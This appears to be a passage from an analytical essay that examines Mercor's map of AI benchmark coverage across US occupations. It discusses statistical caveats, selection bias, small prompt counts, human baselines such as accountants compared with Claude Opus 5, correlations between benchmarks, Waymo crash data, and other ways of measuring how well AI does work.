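| Wage bill | Coverage with low exposure | Coverage with high exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 million | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| $5 billion | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| $50 billion | 6.0% | 16.1% |

The gap between the columns grows from 2 to 10 percentage points, even though exposure triples the odds in every row. A widening gap in a chart like Mercor's can follow from the formula alone, so it would not show that benchmark designers care more about exposure when an occupation is large.

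The error bars on the chart are 95% confidence intervals. Mercor clusters the standard errors by occupation group, which allows for related job tasks being covered or missed together, as when one legal benchmark covers tasks in several legal occupations. Without this correction, the 18,797 job tasks would count as independent pieces of evidence, and the intervals would probably be much too narrow.

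Even after clustering corrects the margin of error, software occupations could account for a good part of the slope, because they have high exposure, large wage bills and a long history of benchmarks. The model fits a smooth curve, so its estimates would rise steadily across the chart even if coverage were high in a few very large occupations and flat everywhere else. Mercor could check this by leaving out the Computer and Math family, or by comparing occupations only with others in their own family.

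### Wage bills are not wages

The finding concerns an occupation's total wage bill, so it does not mean that benchmarks favor well-paid jobs. A million people who earn $50,000 each have a wage bill of $50 billion, which is at the right-hand end of Mercor's chart. Ten thousand people who earn $400,000 each have a wage bill of only $4 billion, even though each of them earns eight times as much.

The regression can't separate the effect of employment from the effect of pay. The log of the wage bill is the log of employment plus the log of the average wage, so a single coefficient on the wage bill forces both to have the same effect. Entering them separately would show whether benchmark designers favor occupations with many workers, high pay, or both. The legal example can't separate them either, since lawyers outnumber legal secretaries and also earn far more.

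Eloundou and colleagues found that an occupation's exposure tends to rise with its wages but hardly varies with the number of people in it. If benchmark designers prefer well-paid work, the regression may attribute part of that preference to exposure.

Mercor also assumes a 40-hour week, which overstates the wage bills of occupations with many part-time workers. Benchmarks cover little of the work in these occupations, so the error probably makes the relationship between coverage and wage bills look slightly weaker than it is.

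How jobs are classified may have the opposite effect. O*NET puts all lawyers into one occupation but divides doctors into many, so lawyers have a larger wage bill than any single medical specialty. Broad occupations also tend to have broad tasks, and it is easier to find five prompts for "legal documents" than for a task that only dermatologists do. Coverage may therefore rise with wage bills partly because of how the government divides work into occupations.

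### Do benchmark designers follow the money?

Mercor's explanation is that benchmark makers choose economically valuable work, and some of them say so. According to Wan and colleagues, OpenAI built GDPval around the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and within each sector gave priority to the knowledge occupations with the largest total pay. Choosing occupations this way almost guarantees the pattern Mercor found. Customer demand also favors such work. Foody writes that AI labs want models that do economically valuable work.

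*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) gives designers similar advice, arguing that test items should have real business value and that experts in the field should write or specify them. Its two example benchmarks test software engineering and management consulting, fields that already had several benchmarks.

Management doesn't fit the explanation that money is the main influence on which work is tested. It has very few test items despite its high economic value, which Wang and colleagues measured for each field by multiplying pay by employment. The exception is milder in Mercor's map, but the share of occupations with covered tasks is still much smaller in Management than in Business and Financial.

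Both studies can be right. Wang and colleagues compared broad fields, using a list of benchmarks that includes many academic tests of tasks such as web shopping and trip planning. Mercor compared individual occupations, using a list it chose partly for economic value. Benchmark designers may pick a field for other reasons and then start with its largest occupation.

### Work that is easy to set and check

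Wang and colleagues conclude that convenience explains the distribution better than economic value does. In their view, designers favor work with instructions that are easy to write and results that are easy to verify. Software is ideal because a designer can describe a bug in a paragraph and run the repaired program to see whether it works. Management is harder to test because a manager's goals are often ambiguous and it can take months to find out whether a decision was good.

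This explanation accounts for the neglect of management and the lack of tests of interpersonal work. But Wang and colleagues inferred it from the mismatch between test items and jobs, without measuring how easy each field is to test. Their evidence would therefore also fit any other reason why software is tested more than management.

If benchmark designers mainly wanted convenience, they should have tested the work of legal secretaries and court clerks before that of lawyers. Much of the secretaries' and clerks' work has clear instructions and a checkable result, such as whether a motion has the right format, whether the file contains every required document, or whether a deadline is in the calendar. A legal memo is harder to grade than any of these.

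Benchmark designers may care less than they used to about whether work is easy to grade. Grading criteria written by experts, like those in APEX and Harvey LAB, are expensive but let designers test work that has no single correct answer. It makes sense to spend that money first on high-value work such as law, so economic value may have become more important in choosing what to test as grading improved.

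Difficulty is another possible reason. Esposito, Zhang and Ansari (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that as models approach the maximum score on existing tests, only the hardest items still distinguish between them, and that designing those items takes elite experts. Esposito has an interest in that conclusion, because he is the chief economist of micro1, which like Mercor supplies human expertise to AI developers. Steunebrink advises designers to aim for problems at the edge of what the best models can do. A test of calendar entries and filing rules might be useful to a law firm, but models might already score near the maximum on the day it was released, so a benchmark designer would have little reason to build it.

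This explanation fits the legal example better than convenience does. It is also less worrying, because models may already do some of the untested clerical work well. Nobody can confirm that without testing it, though, and routine work is not always easy for a model. A court clerk, for example, may need to use an old case management system or notice that two filings with similar names belong to different cases.

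### How much of the pattern comes from Mercor's choices

Mercor acknowledges that its findings about patterns in coverage depend on the 29 benchmarks it chose. One objection, inferred from Mercor's selection rules rather than taken from a published study, is that a list favoring economically valuable benchmarks will tend to show that benchmarks favor economically valuable work.

Mercor's list could favor occupations with large wage bills even if benchmark designers did not. For example, designers might produce 60 suitable benchmarks, 30 for occupations with large wage bills and 30 for occupations with small ones. If Mercor judged 20 of the first group and 9 of the second to be realistic and valuable enough, its list of 29 would contain more than twice as many benchmarks for occupations with large wage bills.

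Mercor's rules call for work that businesses frequently request. Large occupations produce more requests than small ones, so the rules probably favor occupations with large wage bills, even though they don't mention wage bills. APEX also favors these occupations. For the legal part of APEX-1, Mercor chose associates at large law firms rather than legal secretaries, so part of the contrast it reports comes from its own design choices.

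The effect of the cap on benchmarks per job family is harder to assess. Software occupations have large wage bills and high exposure, so leaving out coding benchmarks should weaken the pattern. But the cap also makes room for other families, and if a family gets only one or two benchmarks, they are likely to concern its best-known occupation, such as lawyers in the Legal family.

The agentic criterion may explain some of the relationship between exposure and coverage. Every prompt on the list is something a designer thought a language model could attempt with files and software. Job tasks that match these prompts will usually be ones where a language model could save time, and very few will involve physical work such as roofing or massage. Exposed tasks are therefore very likely to have higher coverage.

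Running the same regression on the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues collected would test the objection. They required only that a benchmark be agentic and related to work, and they didn't favor valuable work or set a cap. If coverage still rose with wage bills after removing GDPval, which selected its occupations by total pay, Mercor's account of what designers do would be much more convincing. Until then, the pattern is good evidence about the 29 benchmarks but weaker evidence about the AI community's motives.

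### Whether the untested work matters

Mercor treats the uneven coverage as a gap to fill, but Kan and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, think testing the whole economy is the wrong aim. They expect early AI revenue to come from a few high-return sectors, so they advise anyone tracking the best models' progress to concentrate on those. On this view, it makes sense to have many tests for chip designers and none for court clerks.

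Their own benchmark, GDPx, covers eleven fields:

- chip design, hardware design, materials science and software engineering
- cybersecurity and biology
- finance, quantitative trading and law
- AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended, and recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI

Kan and colleagues worked with 14 specialized data companies because, they say, problems that today's best models usually fail are hard to write without real expertise. They also consider GDPval badly out of date because OpenAI designed it before agents were widely used. This criticism is separate from their view about breadth, so one could accept it and still want a newer benchmark with at least as many occupations as GDPval.

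Testing a few fields is enough to find the best model if the same models lead in every field. Work by Wan and colleagues offers some support for this. They used language models to write test questions for all 2,087 "detailed work activities" in O*NET, which are general activities that recur across occupations. They then tested models on 20 activities with plenty of real user questions and 20 without. The models' rankings on the two sets were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.86.

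However, an employer usually needs to know whether the best model is good enough for a particular job, and a ranking doesn't measure that. The top-ranked model may still make too many mistakes to handle court filings. In the GDPx results, rankings also differ between demanding fields. Claude Opus 5.5 leads in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design, GPT-6 Astra leads in materials science and recursive self-improvement, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads in biology and narrowly in software engineering. Some of these differences arise because safety filters stop certain models from answering questions about biology, cybersecurity or alignment, which also matters to buyers in those fields.

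Even within a field, scores depend heavily on the prompts. Nearly every model scores zero on the finance and law problems in GDPx, while Mercor's leaderboard shows several models above 65% on APEX-Agents, which also tests banking and law. A law firm couldn't learn from either result how well a model prepares subpoenas.

The argument from revenue requires predicting which sectors will get a high return from AI, and that depends on how well models do the work in each sector. For untested work this is largely a guess, so a field could look unpromising only because nobody has measured it. Insurance, which GDPx leaves out, involves a lot of reading, calculation and correspondence, so models may be no less useful there than in materials science.

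Wan and colleagues argue for testing every kind of work in which people might use AI, because the results could inform decisions about buying and adopting it. They found that people made little or no use of Anthropic's Claude for 79% of the job tasks where a chatbot could save at least a quarter of the time. Missing benchmarks are at most one cause, since companies also need time to reorganize work around a new technology. But a manager deciding whether to let a model prepare court papers would find a test of that work more useful than another test of chip design.

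Broad testing need not be expensive. Wan and colleagues estimate that the questions in GDPval cost more than $500,000 to produce, or about $11,000 for each of its 44 occupations, and that their own questions cost less than $1,000 in total. The cheaper questions are worse because they test chatbots rather than agents and don't ask for finished documents, as GDPval does. But for the occupations in GDPval, the two sets of scores have an average rank correlation of 0.67. That is good enough for a first look at fields with no tests, and designers could then hire experts for the fields where the results are promising or where mistakes would do the most harm.

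## What coverage does and does not say about AI's ability to do a job

A job task is covered if enough test items match it, whether or not any model passes them. A model's ability at a task is how often it produces acceptable work when it attempts the task under normal conditions. Automation happens when an employer uses a model to do work that a person would otherwise do.

Anyone who concludes from a covered job task that AI can do the job has to assume that:

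1. models pass most of the matching prompts
2. they would do about as well on other prompts for the same job task
3. the prompts resemble the work
4. the scores are good compared with those of people in the occupation
5. models can also handle the rest of the occupation's job tasks

The map has no evidence on any of these points. Benchmark scores alone settle only the first. Mercor acknowledges in *AI impact on jobs* that a strong score shows that a model completed a particular assignment, not that it is replacing a professional role.

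### How little five prompts measure

The standard error of a pass rate, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the true pass rate and n is the number of prompts. For a model with a true pass rate of 50% tested on five prompts, it is √(0.25 ÷ 5), or about 22 percentage points. More than a third of the time, the model would pass at most one prompt or at least four, making it look much worse or much better than it is.

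Five prompts are also too few to compare models reliably. A model with a true pass rate of 60% would tie or beat one with a true rate of 80% about 36% of the time.

The next table shows how precision improves with more prompts. The last column gives the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for a model that passes every prompt.

| Matching prompts | Standard error at a 50% pass rate | Lowest plausible pass rate after a perfect score |
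| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 22 points | 48% |
| 25 | 10 points | 86% |
| 100 | 5 points | 96% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 99% |

Running the model many times on the same five prompts helps only a little. It averages out luck in the model's answers but not luck in which prompts the designers wrote. Five prompts about one negotiation provide even less evidence than one would expect from the table, because a model that can handle the negotiation will probably pass all of them.

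A job task needs at least five matching prompts to count as covered, and some have far more. Averages over many job tasks are also fairly precise. If 40 job tasks each had five different prompts, with none shared between tasks, the average pass rate over all 200 prompts would have a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. Five prompts per job task are therefore enough to judge how models do in a broad field, but not whether a model can do a particular job task.

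### Prompts that are simpler than the work

More prompts don't help if all of them leave out the same difficult parts of the work. Brand and Burnham, who work with the research organization Epoch AI, looked for such gaps in three benchmarks of professional work. One was the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients. The longest ones include making a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, which took a freelancer 60 hours. (Only 10 of the projects are public, so the index does not qualify for Mercor's map.)

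| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin of the prompts | Past freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Files the model receives | Only what it needs | Only what it needs | Many irrelevant ones as well |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

In all three benchmarks, the model gets one fixed set of instructions, works alone and hands in its output once. An employee would usually ask what the client wants and revise a draft after feedback. They also have to consider the company's policies and strategy, which the prompts mostly leave out. GDPval is the tidiest of the three because its instructions are complete and the model doesn't have to search a cluttered file system.

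Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on these benchmarks would not mean that AI could do digital jobs from start to finish. They expect AI that scores highly to change those jobs instead, with workers delegating more of the execution and spending more time planning and checking the results. Their argument is about how designers build the prompts, so the large rise in GDPval and APEX-Agents scores since February doesn't weaken it.

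Prompts can also be harder than ordinary work. APEX-Agents used language models to revise some prompts to make them harder, and Brand and Burnham can't tell how far this made those prompts unrepresentative. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model would fail at the everyday version of a task.

*Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to state exactly which claims a benchmark score supports. It asks benchmark designers to name the work activity that a prompt represents, describe the setting in which the model does it, and score the product that a colleague would receive. The paper lists 18 such activities, derived from O*NET, including analysis, inspection, advising and coordination. These are narrower than an occupation but broader than a component skill like summarizing a text.

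Hua and colleagues give the example of a GDPval prompt in which the model plays a federal grants manager and must create a tool for assessing how risky an applicant is. They treat a good result as evidence that the model can produce a specified compliance document, but not that it can administer grants, because nobody uses the tool to review an application and the prompt involves no approval, filing or audit.

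An APEX-SWE prompt comes closer to a finished piece of work. The model must write a script that uploads a file of user data to a dated folder in simulated cloud storage. Automatic tests check that the script runs and that the file arrives, so a pass means the software works in that environment. The task still leaves out much of an engineer's responsibility, such as checking who has access to the data, planning how to undo the change and monitoring it afterwards.

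Hua and colleagues don't regard such omissions as flaws, since every test has to simplify. The mistake is to base a broad claim on a narrow score. Some newer benchmarks leave out less. For example, Surge AI designed DAYJOB, its tax benchmark, around incomplete instructions, conflicting records and problems that the client doesn't know to mention.

### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

Whether a 60% pass rate is good depends on whether people in the occupation pass 40% of the same prompts or 95%. Many benchmarks don't report how well people do. *HumanVQA* (2026) describes an audit of 101 image-understanding benchmarks, in which 52 report no human baseline and only one of the other 49 states how much time people had. Benchmarks of office work may report human baselines more or less often. GDPval includes a human comparison, because in OpenAI's own version experts judge each model's output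 against a human expert's.

Mercor has made a direct comparison for a small amount of accounting work. Barton reported on October 1, 2026, that Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to complete simplified versions of prompts from APEX-Accounting. All were certified public accountants, with an average of about five and a half years of experience. They worked through four scenarios about the month-end close, when a company finalizes its accounts for the month. In each, they had to find the right numbers in the company's working files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

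The table compares accountants working without AI with Claude Opus 5 working alone.

| | Accountants | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | About 37% | 100% |
| Range of scores | 0% to about 90% | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per attempt | Mostly 30 to 180 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Cost per scoring criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

The model outscored even the best accountant. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants but couldn't, because the models scored perfectly on their own and left no room for improvement. The lead is recent. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored close to zero on the same prompts. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%.

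The accountants cost 49 times as much per criterion as the model, partly because they met so few criteria. If they had met all of them in the same time, they would have cost roughly $3.80 per criterion (37% of $10.35), still about 18 times as much as the model. Neither ratio seems to include the time someone would need to check the model's work before relying on it.

A score of 37% doesn't mean that these accountants get most of their work wrong. The prompts are based on ones Mercor wrote to defeat AI models, and their requirements build on one another, so overlooking a single number could ruin most of a result. The prompt writers expected junior accountants to score about 30% and mid-level accountants about 55%. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and had never worked with the company whose files they were searching. One of the writers told Mercor that the traps were realistic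 but that "the conditions and the scoring" drove the results.

The model's perfect record is also weaker evidence than passing 20 different scenarios would be, because its 20 attempts were repeats of the same four. A perfect score on four independent scenarios is compatible with a true pass rate as low as 40% on other scenarios of the same kind. Treating all 20 attempts as independent would raise that limit to 83%, but this would be a mistake when estimating how the model would do on scenarios it hasn't seen.

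Models do noticeably worse on the full benchmark. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 prompts set in ten simulated companies, each with its own accounting system. The best of nine models earned 56.4% in July 2026, and the top score on Mercor's scoreboard reached 71.5% by late November. The accountants attempted only the simplified prompts, so the study can't show whether they would beat a model on the full versions.

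Barton says the results don't make accountants replaceable. The study tested careful searching and precise instruction-following, which models are especially good at. It didn't test talking to clients, working out which questions to ask or building up knowledge of a business over several years. But for well-defined assignments of medium length, the gaps in accuracy, time and cost are large enough to give firms a strong reason to hand the work to models and have accountants check it.

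Barton also expects such comparisons to become harder. As models improve, designers write more difficult prompts, some of which now take several experts tens of hours to build. One person would need similar time and help to complete them. O*NET describes what people do now, so matching prompts to it will make less sense if benchmarks increasingly test work that no single employee does.

### From one job task to the whole job

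Occupations on the map with any coverage have an average of 4.4 covered tasks, out of a typical total of about 20. Even a model that did all the covered tasks perfectly would not have been adequately tested on the other 16 or so.

AI can affect employment without mastering all 20. Suppose ten accountants each spend half of their time on work that a model can do and half on work that it can't. If the amount of work stays the same and checking the model's work takes no time, five accountants could do what remains, so AI could eliminate half of the jobs without being able to do all of any one job. But if lower prices brought in more clients, the firm might keep all ten, so a benchmark score isn't enough to predict how many jobs would be lost.

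Models can also be capable of work that employers haven't given them. The first question in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) is whether AI can do somebody's whole job. Polling shows that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. Barton sees a similar puzzle in national statistics, where productivity growth has barely responded to soaring benchmark scores. Hua and colleagues point out that workplace results depend on how well a system fits the existing workflow, what rules govern it and how people use it, so they want evidence from actual use before anyone makes claims about productivity.

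One way to test whether AI can do a whole job is to have an AI agent do one. Epoch AI's favorite example is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. An experiment like this leaves out very little of the job, but it is slow and involves a single business, so it is closer to a case study than a benchmark.

### Predicting untested work from other scores

Mercor also says it is "very hard to know" how good AI models are at Americans' work, because so many working hours have little or no coverage. This would be too pessimistic if scores on existing benchmarks reliably predicted how well models do untested work.

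Some evidence supports this objection. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as math or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Elsewhere, the same page swaps these two figures, probably by mistake.) A model that does well in one field therefore tends to do well in others. Wan and colleagues found an even closer match between kinds of work with many and few user questions, as the previous section explained.

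Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reaches a similar result by another method, principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation among models as possible. The first sum captures about half of the variation and weights all the main benchmarks positively, so it looks like a measure of general capability. If court clerks' work depended on the same general capability, a model's scores on other benchmarks would indicate at least roughly how well it prepares court papers.

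Models can rank similarly on two benchmarks even when their scores are very different. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any model on both APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, but it scored 30% on the first and 4% on the second. Someone who knew only the APEX-Agents result could have guessed that it would also lead on the Remote Labor Index, but would have had much more trouble guessing its score. Similarly, an employer whose kind of work hasn't been tested might be able to guess which model would do it best, but would find it harder to guess how well.

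The correlations also depend on which models one compares. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark, because newer models are better at nearly everything. The correlations are less useful for choosing among this year's best models. Of the five models shown on a Mercor leaderboard for new prompts in the style of GDPval, Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the new prompts, with 65.3%, but lowest on the original prompts, with 78.6%. The five models' rankings on the two sets have a correlation of about −0.2, even though both sets represent the same kind of work. Five models are far too few for a reliable estimate, and picking the leaders on one set of prompts makes a low correlation more likely. Still, it would be unwise to use the original scores to choose among these models for untested work.

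It is also unclear why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In the "deep" case, models have one underlying ability, and improving it helps with everything. In the "contingent" case, developers improve many separate abilities at once by collecting training data for each. Existing scores would look almost the same in both cases, but in the contingent case models could be weak at the work that has no benchmarks, because nobody has bought training data for it either.

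The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is mild evidence for the contingent case. It separates models that are good at agentic work but weaker at vision and advanced math from models with the opposite profile, and the five models at the agentic end are all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and the gains apparently didn't carry over to math. Researchers also disagree about how many separate factors explain language models' scores. The *ADELE technical blog* cites Burnell and colleagues (2023), who found three, and Ilic (2023), who found one.

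More recent results give the deep case more support. *9 big questions* reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably didn't train them on, and that they rebuild software nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. But a computer can check the answers to both kinds of problem, and Epoch AI considers it less clear how well abilities carry over to work whose results are harder to verify. Much untested office work, such as management, has results that are harder to verify.

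Because scores on different benchmarks are correlated, some predictions about untested work are safe, for example that next year's best models will handle a legal secretary's paperwork better than last year's. The correlation doesn't show whether either year's models are good enough to use.

### Driving, where people measure results directly

Another objection to Mercor's claim is that benchmarks aren't the only way to measure ability. Waymo, for example, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its crashes with those of human drivers in similar conditions. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), the company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries over more than 270 million driverless miles, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse.

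These are Waymo's own figures, but an outside study largely agrees with them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group, examined Waymo's cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that they had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The study found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The overall reduction ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, except in Austin, where the cars crashed slightly more often than people, though the sample there was small.

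This crash record is much better evidence of ability than any benchmark score because it covers hundreds of millions of miles on real roads and includes a comparison with human drivers. A map of benchmarks would not include it because it isn't a set of public test items.

However, the evidence is about one company's specialized system in particular places. The abstract of *Rise of the machines* limits the study's results to the driverless vehicles it examined. The results don't show whether a general-purpose model, the type that most of the map's benchmarks test, could drive a car. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so a record built over years may not describe the current system. He also noted that remote staff help the cars when they have problems, so the crash figures reflect both machine and human work.

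Crash rates also leave out some failures. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them drove into a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so these incidents would not appear in its crash statistics.

The larger problem is that the method could be used for few other occupations. Governments and insurers have recorded car crashes for decades, so a human baseline already exists for driving, but hardly anyone counts how often court clerks misfile documents. Evidence like Waymo's also arrives only after a company has deployed its system in public. Hua and colleagues therefore see a lasting role for benchmarks, which provide public, repeatable evidence before anyone relies on a system.

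### Workers' ratings and automatic exams

For desk work, the MIT FutureTech study *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* is a more serious challenge to Mercor's claim. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 6,648 O*NET job tasks, about seven times as many as the map counts as covered. They selected tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and created one or two text assignments for each. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each assignment. People with experience of the work then rated the responses from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them.

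Across all models, 60% of responses were good enough to use without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Success rates for the lowest standard, use without edits, ranged from 49.8% in the Legal family to 69.0% in Installation, Maintenance and Repair. The success rate fell only slightly for longer assignments, by about 6.6 percentage points when an assignment took a person ten times as long.

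The map excludes evidence like this because the models wrote text instead of carrying out agentic work. The study also has at most two assignments per job task, so it would do little to help a job task reach the five-prompt threshold. But it includes a human standard and covers almost the whole range of American occupations. "Very hard to know" is too strong if the question is roughly how well models do the written part of work in each job family.

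The study has only one or two assignments for any particular job task, so it is much less useful at that level. It also includes only work that a model can address in text, so the 69.0% for repair workers covers things like written instructions, not the repairs themselves. The raters judged what they read, without using it in a workplace. The newest models in the trend estimates date from the third quarter of 2025. Frontier models at that time succeeded on about 70% of assignments that take a person an hour and a half, so current models are probably better than the averages suggest.

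Automatically generated exams could be a cheaper and more easily updated source of evidence. In *Self-building benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) had a language model write practical exams for job tasks, along with the materials, answer keys and grading programs. Of the 2,058 core tasks they considered in business, computing and management, only 149 (7%) were suitable for a text-only exam without tools. The leading models had median scores of 65–79% on these exams. Average scores rose from 40.5% for models released in 2024 to 66% for those released in 2025.

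The 7% is far below the share of work that Mertens and colleagues could study. The exams left out job tasks that require tools or materials such as images, whereas Mertens and colleagues also included tasks that only partly involve text. Experienced workers can judge open-ended responses that would be hard for a program to grade, but they are slower and more expensive, and their opinions may differ. Neither method yet tests whether a model can carry out an assignment across a company's files and software. So for a legal secretary's work, existing evidence can indicate whether a model writes a decent letter to a client, but not whether it would file a motion with the right court before the deadline.
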